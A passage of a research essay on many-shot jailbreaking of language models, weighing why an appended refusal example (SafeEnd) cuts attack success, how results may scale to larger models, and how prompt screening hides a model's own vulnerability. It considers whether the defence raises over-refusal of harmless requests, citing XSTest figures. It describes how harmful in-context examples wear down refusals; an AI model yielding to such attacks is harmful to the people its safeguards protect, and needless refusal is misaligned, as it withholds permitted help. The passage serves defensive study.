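Recency might explain the result. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples had more influence just before the request than at the start of the prompt, and the same might be true of a refusal. But Kejia Chen and colleagues moved their example both closer to the answer and past the request. Placing it between the last shot and the request would separate the two changes. If the attack's success rate still fell to about 4%, recency would be enough to explain the result.

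Another possibility is that the refusal acts as a cue the model learned in safety training. That training has produced many replies that begin in similar ways, so a refusal just before the answer may make another refusal likely. Such a cue could work whether the shots had weakened the safety signal or taught the model to comply. Anthropic's warnings show that a safety cue doesn't have to be a refusal, although only one of the two warnings came after the request.

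The example might also renew attention to the request. Its tokens can attend to the request and carry information from it forward, and a question about security might increase attention to the harmful parts. Extra text alone is unlikely to have this effect, because Llama 3.1 8B refused less often in Shah and colleagues' tests when more of the surrounding text came after the request. Researchers could append neutral text, an ordinary question with a helpful answer, or a refusal, all of the same length, and measure attention to the request in each case. If the refusal restored safety without increasing that attention, renewed attention could not be the reason.

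The model might also be refusing for reasons unrelated to the request. It doesn't simply copy the last refusal, since the appended refusal had little effect on harmless prompts. Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and its score on school maths problems fell by only 0.3 points. But these tests used ordinary prompts, and harmful shots followed by a refusal may make a model more likely to refuse any request. No test checked this by placing a harmless request after the same harmful shots and final refusal.

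SafeEnd also lowered the success rate of Crescendo to 0% in all four models, although that multi-turn attack contains no series of harmful examples to learn from. A defence that works so broadly probably strengthens refusal in general. That makes it useful, but it also makes it harder to infer from its success how any one attack weakens refusal.

### From small models to large ones

The clearest results on slopes and labels come from an 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models may well behave differently. Larger models learned faster from harmful shots in Anthropic's tests, and needed more training to suppress a behaviour in Arora and colleagues' artificial experiments. A few thousand training examples might therefore achieve less in a frontier model, although a larger model could also learn to tell a real conversation from an attacker's imitation more reliably.

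Commercial models resisted the attack much better in Kejia Chen and colleagues' tests. Without SafeEnd, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with about 10% of requests. The attack's success rate still rose with the number of shots in the two other models tested on longer prompts, reaching 10.7% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% in DeepSeek-V3 at 256 shots. All four models now have newer successors, so these figures don't describe today's most capable models.

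A low success rate against a commercial service doesn't show what happens inside the model, because it may result from the model's own training or from a separate system that screens the prompt. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had deployed mitigations on its systems, and that its most successful methods classified and modified the prompt before the model received it. If a screening system blocks the attack, the model itself could still be as vulnerable to harmful examples as before.
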